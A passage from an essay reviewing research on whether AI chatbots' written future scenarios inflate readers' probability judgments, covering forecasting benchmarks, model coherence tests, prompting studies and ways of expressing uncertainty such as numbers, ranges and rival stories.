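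Participants said the readings rarely changed their decisions but sometimes changed the timing. One woman was strongly considering leaving her job but stayed after the chatbot advised her not to resign in 2025, advice that matched worries she already had. Several found comfort in answers they only half believed. People can take comfort in a story without thinking its events more likely, so the popularity of chatbot fortune-telling isn't evidence that its users are badly calibrated.

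### How close the evidence comes

The table puts the studies in rough order of how directly they bear on whether a model's scenario inflates judged probability.

| Study | What people read | What they judged | Main weakness for this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palta and colleagues | Short arguments by a model | How likely an everyday answer was, in words | No story and no percentages |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Explanations of different lengths | The probability that an answer was correct | No future event |
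| Lin and colleagues | A fortune-teller's account of their future | Confidence in an outcome, from 0 to 100 | 17 people and no control group |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | A personal story they wrote with a model | Closeness and policy attitudes | No question about likelihood |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Forecasting advice | The answers to real forecasting questions | Advice instead of a story |
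| Marusich and colleagues, Palod and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues | Explanations of a model's answers | Which answers were right | No story and no future event |
| Naito and Shirado | No prediction before their first choice | Which boxes to take | No text to be persuaded by |

Lin and colleagues measured a numerical change after a model described people's futures, but they had no control group, so they can't attribute the change to the text. None of the other teams asked people for the probability of a future event before and after they read a scenario, or compared readers' estimates with those of people who hadn't read one. The claim that chatbots' scenarios inflate probability estimates therefore combines the finding that stories written by people can raise estimates with the finding that text written by models can make unlikely answers seem more plausible.

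The combination is reasonable but could fail. People might discount a chatbot's story because they know it writes whatever they ask for, or reject it over a single implausible detail, as some participants did with the 14-month wait. But a chatbot can adapt its story to the reader and answer objections, unlike the printed sentences in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, so the effect could just as well be larger than in the older studies.

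## Can language models judge how likely their own scenarios are?

A chatbot could counter some of this inflation by giving readers an estimate of how likely its story is. But a confident wrong estimate might mislead readers more than no estimate. So advice on how a model should express uncertainty depends on how accurate its estimates are, and on whether they stay as accurate once its input includes a vivid story.

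### Forecasting real events

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, at least on questions with a clear answer and a date. ForecastBench is an ongoing contest in which AI systems give probabilities for future events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and gathers forecasts from several models. Another model then evaluates their reasoning and gives the final probability.

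The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with today's systems. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

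Another objection is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price with each question it takes from prediction markets and similar sites. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters in the contest by 11 August had reliably beaten that price, and neither had the superforecasters. A system can therefore do well on these questions by staying close to the price. That wouldn't help it with a private question, such as whether one claims handler will lose her job, because there is no market on it.

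A live contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in summer 2026, so the best human forecasters may still have a small lead.

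These bots are mostly specialised systems, and a chatbot writing a story doesn't use their methods. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised ones. He also listed conditional forecasts as an open problem, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Every step of a scenario after the first needs a conditional forecast. So a model's record on ordinary questions is a reason to ask it for the probability of the outcome, but a weaker reason to trust its estimate of the probability of step six given steps one to five.

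### Do a model's estimates agree with one another?

Anyone can check whether a model's probabilities contradict each other, even when its forecast is for 2030 and can't be verified yet. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models 60 short situations, such as a student preparing for an exam with some topics still unfamiliar. They asked for the probability that the student passes and, in a separate request, the probability that the student doesn't. The two should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 104% and 117% for 14 models and below 100% for the other two. The table shows averages from a smaller pilot run.

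| Model | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57% | 56% | 113% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54% | 56% | 110% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 56% | 106% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48% | 56% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 49% | 92% |

Cho and Koshiyama measure optimism as the sum of the two estimates minus 100, so overestimating failure raises the score as much as overestimating success. A total above 100% therefore can't establish optimism. Claude Haiku 4.5 counts as optimistic although it gave bad outcomes a higher average probability than good ones. A simpler explanation is that most of these models overestimate whichever outcome they are asked about. The students who judged a heart patient's survival or death for Redelmeier and colleagues didn't do this.

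The totals were correct when the situation included a base rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, because the models repeated it. This shows that the models can use a base rate they are given, but not that they will look for one.

Cho and Koshiyama also tested five models on the conjunction rule, and the models broke it in 0% to 10% of cases. The same models did much worse when evidence for or against an outcome built up over several steps. Their estimates should then have risen or fallen steadily, but in English they failed to do so in 28% to 33% of comparisons. Across ten languages, the highest failure rate was 47%, for Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese. Some of these failures may be random variation, since a model can give different answers to the same question. A scenario is also a series of steps, so a model that never breaks the conjunction rule could still misjudge how much each step changes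 the chance of the ending.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested newer models on the law of total probability, which says that an overall probability must equal the average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each condition is. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that the claims handler's employer signs a software contract. It puts her chance of losing her job at 20% if the company signs and 5% if it doesn't. Her overall chance has to be

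0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%

If the model answers 20% when someone asks directly about her job, it has contradicted itself by giving the conditional probability as the overall one.

Potash gave seven models short sets of records, such as an inspection log for a machine with three possible faults, and asked for each probability in a separate request. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the figures implied by their other answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Smaller models were less consistent, especially on claims that depended on several linked claims all being true and on evidence given in words like "usually". On these, the average gap was as large as that between 50% and 69% for Claude Haiku 5.5, and between 50% and 65% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

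A scenario is also a set of linked claims, so these gaps are the relevant ones. On linked claims, Haiku's direct answers tended to be too high compared with its other answers, while Gemini's tended to be too low, so users can't apply the same correction to every model.

A model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. On a log-odds scale, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were about four times as far from the correct probability as from its own implied figure. Disagreement can still help a user spot some bad estimates before anyone knows the outcome. When a model's two figures differed widely, its direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when they nearly matched. This is partly inevitable, since two conflicting answers can't both be right.

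Asking again helps with some models but not others. When Potash reworded the questions, GLM 5.3's contradictions mostly pointed in different directions, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but Gemini's mostly persisted. Longer reasoning made no clear difference.

### Familiar puzzles and edited ones

A low rate of conjunction errors could mean that models apply the rule, or that they have seen the famous examples. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave a classic problem of the Linda type and an edited version to Jev, a model that makes quick choices for other software and returns probabilities instead of text. Jev answered the classic problem correctly all 500 times, but it answered the edited version incorrectly all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%.

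The team then wrote 30 more scenarios, and Jev chose the wrong answer in 54% of responses. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. On two others, swapping the order of the answers changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%. Imperatrice and colleagues say that these results don't establish memorisation. Jev is also a single fast model built for a different job from a chatbot's.

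Chatbots have shown a similar weakness with other puzzles. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious. One original puzzle describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and they can never all end up the same colour. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one and they all end up maroon. Models that solved the hard originals often failed the easy versions, sometimes by repeating the reasoning for the original. Every model did better when the researchers put the same easy logic in a new setting, such as football fans who change teams. This is good evidence that memory of the originals interfered with the models' reasoning. The models tested are now more than a year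 old.

This makes older results hard to interpret. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten of their classic questions about beliefs correctly, while Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. The newer model may have reasoned better or remembered more. Memory probably doesn't fully explain chatbots' low error rates, however. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) cites a study in which GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of its judgments and people in 58.5% of theirs. Models seem to make this error less often than people, but a correct answer about Linda is weak evidence that a model will avoid it in a new story about an insurance company.

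### When the story is part of the input

If a chatbot writes an eight-step story and the user then asks in the same conversation how likely it is, the model's input includes the whole story. No published experiment seems to have compared a model's estimates with and without a story it had just written, but several have tested the effect of shorter pieces of text.

Adding one favourable sentence to a situation in OptimismBench raised two models' estimates by 13 to 15 percentage points, and adding an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. One of the favourable sentences was that a startup had kept several customers through more than one contract. That is real evidence of success, so the estimates should have risen, but we don't know by how much. A chatbot's story contains many such sentences, though, and the chatbot may have invented all of them. If the model treats them as facts, its estimate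 will be too high. In Palta and colleagues' experiment, supporting arguments also raised models' ratings of correct answers.

Labelling a claim as hearsay slightly reduces its effect on a model's probability estimates. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely a statement was before and after giving them one more sentence. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The added sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Across 15 model set-ups, the estimates moved an average of 16 to 29 percentage points in the right direction. The hearsay wording reduced this movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 set-ups and made little difference in the other two.

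Nobody knows the correct size of these changes, so the experiment can't show whether models trust hearsay too much. But it suggests that writing "in this scenario" before each event wouldn't stop the events from affecting a later estimate. A label can also cause errors, since in some set-ups the hearsay wording made estimates move the wrong way more often.

A language model can give a claim more credence just because the claim appears in a question. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. A model that has no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate request, 60% to 1990. They tested this with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, asking for its confidence in each of ten possible answers. Its total confidence was higher on average for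 questions it had answered wrongly, which suggests that a model is most suggestible when it has the least information.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that it may not be strictly irrational for a model to judge a claim more likely because a person mentioned it, since that person may have a reason to believe it. That reasoning doesn't apply when the claim comes from a story the model wrote on request, because the model would be treating its own invention as evidence.

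### Comparing a claim with its rivals

As a remedy, Wang and Stengel-Eskin have the model judge alternatives to its claim, which they call distractors. Suppose someone asks what the insurer will do about the claims handler's team by March, and the model answers that the insurer will make people redundant.

1. The model writes alternatives. These might be that the company freezes hiring but keeps everyone, that it leaves the team as it is, and that it cuts jobs in the team.
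2. In separate requests, the model states its confidence in each claim. Say it gives 60% to redundancies, 50% to the hiring freeze, 40% to no change and 60% to job cuts.
3. Another program checks which claims contradict one another. "Job cuts" is just another way of saying "redundancies", so it gets a weight of zero. Partial overlaps get a weight between zero and one.
4. The remaining figures add up to 150%. Dividing by this total turns 60% into 40%. If the total had been below 100%, the original figure would have stayed.
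5. The model answers the open question several more times. If it says "redundancies" in three answers out of ten, that gives a second figure of 30%.
6. The final estimate is the average of 40% and 30%, which is 35%.

Step four has the same form as Tversky and Koehler's formula for judged probability, and the method makes the model unpack both sides of the question.

On two sets of factual questions and a set of biographies, the method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by about 6 to 9 percentage points compared with the best alternative. With ten requests, it did better than asking the question 100 times and counting the answers. But the researchers didn't test it on forecasts. Unlike factual questions, which each have one right answer, forecasts about a company involve possible futures that overlap and can't all be listed.

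The division also assumes that suggestibility raises the model's estimate for every claim by the same factor. Suppose the model would have given the three outcomes 20%, 40% and 40%, but a vivid story about redundancies raised the 20% to 60%. The total is then 140%, and dividing the 60% by it gives 43%, still more than twice the original estimate. Rescaling had the same limit for Tetlock's experts. The method should therefore work best when the story isn't in the conversation.

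### Instructions that help and instructions that hurt

If a story can bias an estimate, an instruction to think about base rates might correct it. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 the same 100 forecasting questions with 38 different prompts. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and these models averaged about 0.21 to 0.23. The table shows the plain question and six of the instructions added to it.

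| Instruction | Average forecast | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | – |
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would have this outcome | 42.7% | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | 42.8% | −0.011 |
| Imagine the event has happened or failed to happen, and explain why (a "premortem") | 46.9% | −0.008 |
| Imagine different scenarios | 44.4% | −0.007 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | +0.030 |
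| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | 47.0% | +0.033 |

Only the two instructions at the bottom made a reliable difference in the main analysis, and both made forecasts worse. The two about similar cases and base rates seemed to help slightly, and in a simpler analysis their benefit was unlikely to be due to chance. Surprisingly, asking for Bayesian reasoning did harm, even though Bayes' rule is the correct way to update an estimate. The models may have made up likelihood ratios and followed them to extreme answers, since their forecasts were further from 50% with this instruction than with any other.

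Of the 38 instructions, the premortem and scenario ones are the closest to writing a story first, and neither moved the average forecast by more than two percentage points. That is some evidence against a large effect. But the team's wording of these instructions in a later combined prompt asks the model to imagine both the event happening and it not happening, so the two stories could cancel out. A user who asks how a war might start gets only the story in which it happens.

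A prompt from the second study comes closer to a one-sided story. It told models to restate the question as a fact about the future, such as "Biden is the U.S. president on January 1 2025". They then had to think of two or three other statements that would make it more or less likely if true, estimate the odds given each one, and give a final answer. Forecasts with this prompt averaged 50%, while no model's average across all the study's prompts was above 45%. It was also the only prompt that reliably reduced accuracy. Stating the event as a fact may have raised the estimates, as in Koehler's account of people who assume a hypothesis is true before judging it. But the prompt also changed the format from percentages to odds, so the cause is uncertain.

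Asking models for more numbers doesn't reliably improve their estimates. In Jhang's hearsay experiment, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one produced fewer answers at the extremes of the scale, but in most set-ups the estimates also responded less to new evidence. In Jhang's other study, having models attach weights to their five estimates increased the average error on probability problems with known answers by 2.75 percentage points.

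### Why plausibility isn't enough

A model may represent what can happen more accurately than its answers show. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied sentences about events that are probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". They recorded the numbers inside a model as it processed pairs of sentences from different categories, then averaged the differences to get a direction for sorting new sentences. In models with at least two billion parameters, this direction sorted sentences at least as well as the probability the model gave to each sentence as text, and sometimes much better.

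The internal measurements also matched people's judgments in some detail. Sentences that fell between two categories inside the model were the ones people disagreed about. Some directions tracked how likely people thought an event was, and others tracked how easy it was to picture.

Such measurements were designed to separate kinds of event, not to estimate a scenario's probability. Chilling a drink with snow, for example, is possible but rare. Likewise, all eight steps of the claims handler's story are plausible, but the story as a whole is unlikely. A measurement that partly tracks how easily people can picture an event would also be highest for the vivid stories that most need correcting. Lepori and colleagues studied open models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading chatbots.

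### Before the story, after it or separately?

It is best to ask for an estimate before the chatbot writes the story, in a separate conversation that contains only the outcome, the date and any facts the user has checked. The user should ask for a base rate and for ways the outcome could fail to happen as well as ways it could happen. The chatbot can then write the story in another conversation, so the story can't affect the estimate.

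Estimating the probability after writing the story might help, because the story could bring up a route to the outcome that the model had missed. The small gain from the premortem instruction is consistent with this, though it could be chance. But the user can drop the story and keep this benefit by checking any new facts it raised, adding them to the first request in plain words, and asking again.

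Several kinds of test on many models provide fairly strong evidence that wording and added text change models' estimates. The evidence that a model's own story inflates its estimate is indirect, and the effect may be small in the newest models. Asking for the estimate separately from the story is still the safer choice, since it takes only one extra request, but it won't help if the model has no good basis for an estimate. For the claims handler's job, a model might have information about how often insurers cut staff but none about her manager, her team or the contract on her employer's desk.

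## How should a model signal uncertainty when it describes a possible future?

A good estimate doesn't help readers who misunderstand it. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military advisers, to assess a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30% but told Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good, though the general who wrote the report had expected people to read it as "not too good".

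A model can express a scenario's likelihood in words or in numbers. It can also add a general disclaimer, or structure the answer so that the reader sees more than the story.

### Words

Psychologists call expressions such as "likely" or "a fair chance" verbal probabilities. These expressions fit easily into a story, but the writer has to turn an estimate into words that the reader must then turn back into an estimate.

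To prevent misunderstandings, the IPCC defines "very likely" in its reports as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers to read sentences from one of these reports and say what probabilities the phrases conveyed. Their answers for both phrases were much closer to 50% than the definitions allow. Letting volunteers consult the table of definitions made little difference, but printing the range next to the phrase in each sentence brought their answers closer to the official meaning. In 2014 Budescu's team reported a similar study in 24 countries, where answers were again closer to the definitions when the range accompanied the phrase. If people read a chatbot's answer in the same way, calling a scenario "very unlikely" could leave them with an estimate well above 10%.

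Language models interpret probability words such as "possible" much as people do, with some exceptions. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 words and phrases into percentages, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people. The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. People also disagree with each other about "possible", which some take to mean almost no chance and others about 50%. This makes "one possible future" a particularly unclear description of a scenario.

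Most models also gave "unlikely" a higher probability than people do. If a model uses the word for that same probability when it writes, readers will think the event less likely than the model estimates. Budescu found the opposite error, so readers can't correct for both by always adjusting their estimates in the same direction.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate request what number that word meant. Most models gave roughly the original number. A few did no better than chance, so readers can infer almost nothing about those models' estimates from the words they use.

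A model can also describe its own uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from an AI search tool. When the tool hedged in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

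Hedges like "I'm not sure" suit factual questions better than forecasts, because they describe what the speaker knows and not how likely the event is. Friedman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin. Most people would be highly confident that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. A model could be just as confident that a particular war has a 1% chance of starting next year. If it writes "I'm not sure whether there will be a war", a reader might think the chance is closer to 50%. "I'd put it at about 1%" avoids this and is still in the first person, though Kim's team didn't test hedges of that kind.

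### Numbers and ranges

American intelligence agencies use a standard that sorts probability phrases into seven ranges. "Very unlikely", for example, covers 5% to 20%. If the claims handler had a 6% chance of losing her job and a colleague had a 19% chance, an analyst following the standard would call both losses "very unlikely".

Friedman and colleagues measured how much such categories reduce accuracy. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made for the Good Judgment Project, replaced each number with the midpoint of a wider range, and calculated how much the Brier score, a measure of error, rose.

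| Ranges | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, as in the intelligence standard | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three, such as "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two, such as "we judge" that something is or isn't so | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their errors were tiny to begin with. If someone gives a 1% chance to an event that doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0001. With seven equal ranges, the 1% becomes about 7%, and the squared error becomes about 51 times as large, though still only 0.005. Even so, the difference can change a decision. The port's flood barrier is worth building if the chance of a flood is above 2%, so the port would build it at 7% but not at 1%.

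Intelligence analysts have often resisted numbers because they imply more precision than anyone has. The textbook author Mark Lowenthal asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. The table partly supports his view, since using the standard's seven ranges reduced most forecasters' accuracy very little. But the calculation assumes that readers know the ranges and think of the midpoint. Kennedy didn't, and neither did Budescu's volunteers, so words probably reduce accuracy more than the table suggests. The forecasts were also made only 76 days ahead on average, so they aren't evidence of how precise anyone can be about 2035.

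A chatbot should give a number, rounded to the precision its evidence supports. About three-quarters of the forecasts in the data were multiples of 5%, which seems precise enough for most questions a chatbot answers. Near zero, it should use smaller steps, because a 1% risk is very different from a 5% risk.

A range such as "between 2% and 10%" shows how much the estimate might change with better information. Friedman and colleagues point out that if every probability in a range is equally credible, the range has the same expected value as its midpoint, so using the range doesn't change a choice that depends only on the average outcome. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that numerical ranges lowered people's trust in figures such as unemployment statistics only slightly, while a verbal warning that the true figure might be higher or lower lowered it more. However, those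 figures described the present, and people may react differently to forecasts.

### General disclaimers

Scenario writers often rely on a disclaimer such as "this is a scenario, not a prediction". Citrini's essay and *AI 2027* both had one, but some readers still seem to have treated the scenarios as forecasts. The same disclaimer could also accompany a story with a 40% chance of happening or one with a 0.4% chance, so it doesn't help readers judge how likely the story is.

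Research on fiction gives another reason to doubt that such warnings work. In 2006, Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio had students read short stories that contained false statements. The students later gave some of these as answers on a general knowledge test, and warning them about errors before they read the stories didn't reduce this. Having them press a key each time they noticed an error reduced it but didn't eliminate it. In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found that a story influenced readers' beliefs about equally whether it was labeled fact or fiction.

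Neither experiment had participants estimate the probability of a future event, but the results suggest that readers need to encounter the uncertainty during the story and do something with it, instead of just reading one warning.

### An estimate before the story

A model can give the base rate and its estimate before describing how the event might happen. This order keeps the story from influencing the estimate, but whether it helps readers is less certain.

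In a 1973 experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told one group of people that psychologists had interviewed 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told a second group that they had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Both groups then read short descriptions of some of the men and estimated how likely each was to be an engineer. The estimates averaged 55% in the first group and 50% in the second. By Bayes' rule, if 50% was right for the second group, the first group should have answered about 84%. People used the base rate properly when they had no description to read, so the descriptions seem to have led them to neglect it.

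Jon Krosnick and colleagues found in 1990 that the base rate had more influence when people read it after the description. So a model should probably repeat its estimate in a sentence at the end of a scenario. Nobody appears to have tested this order effect with scenarios.

### A probability at each step

A model could also give the probability of each step in the story, given the steps before it, and multiply these to get the probability of the whole story. This addresses the error of mistaking the chance of one step for the chance of the story, and readers would see the uncertainty as they read.

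Giving a probability for each step also creates new risks. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of that exact story only, so the answer still needs a separate probability for the outcome, however it comes about. Eight doubtful conditional forecasts can look more scientific than one number, and someone who skims the claims handler's story might remember the 80% because it appears eight times. No published experiment seems to have compared readers who saw such figures with readers who didn't, so it would be safer to use a few broad steps than many narrow ones.

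### A rival story

Psychologists have better evidence that explaining an alternative corrects people's estimates. Hirt and Markman asked 115 baseball fans to estimate the chance that the Montreal Expos would win their seven-team division in 1993. Before estimating, some fans explained how the Expos might win, and some of those fans then explained how another team might win.

| What the fans explained | Average estimate that the Expos would win |
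|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| A win for the Expos | 69% |
| A win for the Expos, then one for the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| A win for the Expos, then one for the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| A win for the Expos, then one for a team they chose themselves | 45% |
| A win for the Expos, then one for the Florida Marlins | 64% |

The second explanation removed most or all of the effect, unless it was about the Marlins, a team in its first season that fans expected to finish last. A rival story therefore has to be believable. If a chatbot tells a claims handler a story in which she is made redundant, then one in which she becomes chief executive, she may conclude that redundancy is the only realistic outcome.

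The alternative doesn't have to be the exact opposite. In another experiment by Hirt and Markman, 307 students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, then judged whether taking risks makes firefighters better at their job. The information favoured neither answer. Explaining why risk-taking might help, or why it might hurt, moved students' judgments toward the answer they explained. But when students went on to explain why it might make no difference, their judgments were about the same as those of students who had explained nothing.

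Explaining even a second version of the same outcome can reduce bias. In a third experiment, 548 students read about two invented football teams, and some explained both a narrow and a convincing win for the same team. Their predictions were not biased towards that team, although they still remembered more facts in its favour. Hirt and Markman think that a second explanation makes people realise that the result is hard to predict, so they consider other possibilities.

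If the claims handler's estimate of losing her job is inflated, it is safer for a chatbot to describe a future in which she keeps her job than a second way she could lose it. Research on unpacking predicts that a second way would raise her estimate, since she would have two routes in mind instead of one. The football experiment may have come out differently because two margins of victory are not two separate causes.

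Participants in these experiments wrote the explanations themselves, while a chatbot's user reads finished ones. Reading may be enough, since the counterarguments that GPT-4o wrote for Palta's participants cancelled most of the effect of its supporting arguments on wrong answers. A bigger problem is that Hirt and Markman asked about only one of the seven teams' chances of winning. When Tetlock's experts considered many futures, they gave them probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. A model that offers several stories should therefore also give probabilities for their outcomes that add up correctly.

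### How many alternatives?

Considering more alternatives doesn't always reduce bias. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker studied hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out think it was more predictable than it was. They asked people to list either two or ten ways in which an event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten found it hard, and trying made their hindsight bias stronger. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the event could hardly have turned out any other way.

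This may not happen when a chatbot supplies the list, because the reader doesn't have to struggle to think of alternatives. But a chatbot that tells readers to come up with ten alternatives themselves could make the problem worse. Asking for two would be more sensible.

Software can also search for alternatives systematically. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) describe a program that starts from a description of the present and a set of rules about which events can follow which. It then produces one scenario for every outcome it can reach within a fixed number of events. They argue that workshop participants tend to drift towards familiar futures, while their program is not biased towards any particular future.

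In one test, the program started with relations between six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. It produced eight scenarios, in which five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three of those five pairs did go to war in the next five years, and none of the other ten did. Five pairs picked at random would include all three only about 2% of the time. But anyone who follows the news could name some hostile pairs, so doing better than random choice shows little. The researchers also published the test after the wars had started, so knowing about them could have influenced the rules they wrote. In a second test, the program's scenarios included the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

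The program doesn't rank its scenarios by likelihood, which could mislead readers. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who divide probability among listed possibilities tend to give each a similar share. Someone who reads eight scenarios might therefore give each about one chance in eight, even if some are far less likely. Varied scenarios help people notice possibilities they had overlooked, but readers also need to know how likely each one is.

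### What developers ask of their models

In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version groups its guidance under five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Giving an accurate probability alongside a scenario would serve both values.

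The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier version made "express uncertainty" a guideline, the weakest kind of rule, which context alone can override. The rule against lying was stronger. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the newest version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

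Models don't always follow these rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". When OpenAI tested compliance with an earlier version, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The scores cover many kinds of behaviour, so a model could do well overall and still handle scenarios badly.

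Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sets out its aims in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it also uses in training. A summary with the same title lists being "calibrated" as part of honesty. It also quotes Anthropic's view that the risk of Claude being overly cautious is as real as the risk of it being harmful or dishonest.

Fiction is an example of what Anthropic calls a "performative assertion", a statement that both sides know isn't the speaker's own view. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives the examples of playing a character and acting as devil's advocate. Claude can therefore write a story about a war without claiming that the war will happen. If someone then asks how likely the war is, Claude's answer is a sincere claim and should be calibrated.

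This distinction is sensible, but it concerns the speaker's honesty, and an honest story can still inflate a reader's estimate. Story and claim are also hard to tell apart when both appear in the same answer. If a scenario includes a line about insurers having cut claims staff by a fifth since 2024, the claims handler can't tell whether this is a fact about the industry or part of the plot. A model could avoid the confusion by putting real facts in a separate paragraph before the story.

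### Fiction, planning and decisions

How much a model should say about probability depends on why the user wants the scenario. A novelist who asks for a chapter about a stock market crash doesn't need a base rate, because it would spoil the chapter and the novel's readers would never see it. Fiction can also influence beliefs, but the research on warnings suggests that a disclaimer would do little to prevent this.

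Someone planning for a range of events mainly needs variety. A port manager might want scenarios for four different disruptions, including some that seem unlikely, to see whether the port could cope. Probabilities become important when the manager has to choose which disruptions to spend money preparing for.

A probability estimate matters most when the user is about to act on the answer. If the claims handler is deciding whether to take a lower-paid job elsewhere and asks how she might lose her current one, she mainly needs the probability, and the story is optional.

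People with any of these purposes can ask the same question. "How could the next financial crisis start?" might come from a novelist, a bank's risk manager or someone about to sell their pension investments. A model can often infer the purpose from the rest of the conversation, or it can ask. If the purpose is still unclear, it could give the probability estimate in one sentence and then tell the story, which would be only a minor inconvenience to a novelist.

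People copy and share scenarios, as they did with the Citrini essay, and a probability in a separate message is easily lost. A model could put the probability in the title, for example "How a crisis could start in 2028 (about a 2% chance)". No one seems to have tested whether readers notice or remember such titles.

Hedging every answer would be a mistake, however. If a model adds the same warning to every scenario, readers can't use it to tell likely scenarios from unlikely ones. They may also learn to skip the warning, and then miss it when it matters. Suppose the claims handler has read ten stories about events that "could" happen, and then asks about a danger with a 60% chance. If the model says only that this "could" happen too, she may not take it seriously enough.

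Vague hedges also protect the speaker more than the reader, because nobody can show that "this could happen" was wrong. Kennedy's advisers could defend "a fair chance" after the Bay of Pigs invasion failed. Writing "30%" would have given him a clearer warning and left a clearer record of their estimate.

### A rewritten answer

Suppose the claims handler asks a chatbot how she might lose her job by the end of next March, to help her decide whether to look for another one. The chatbot might write something like this.

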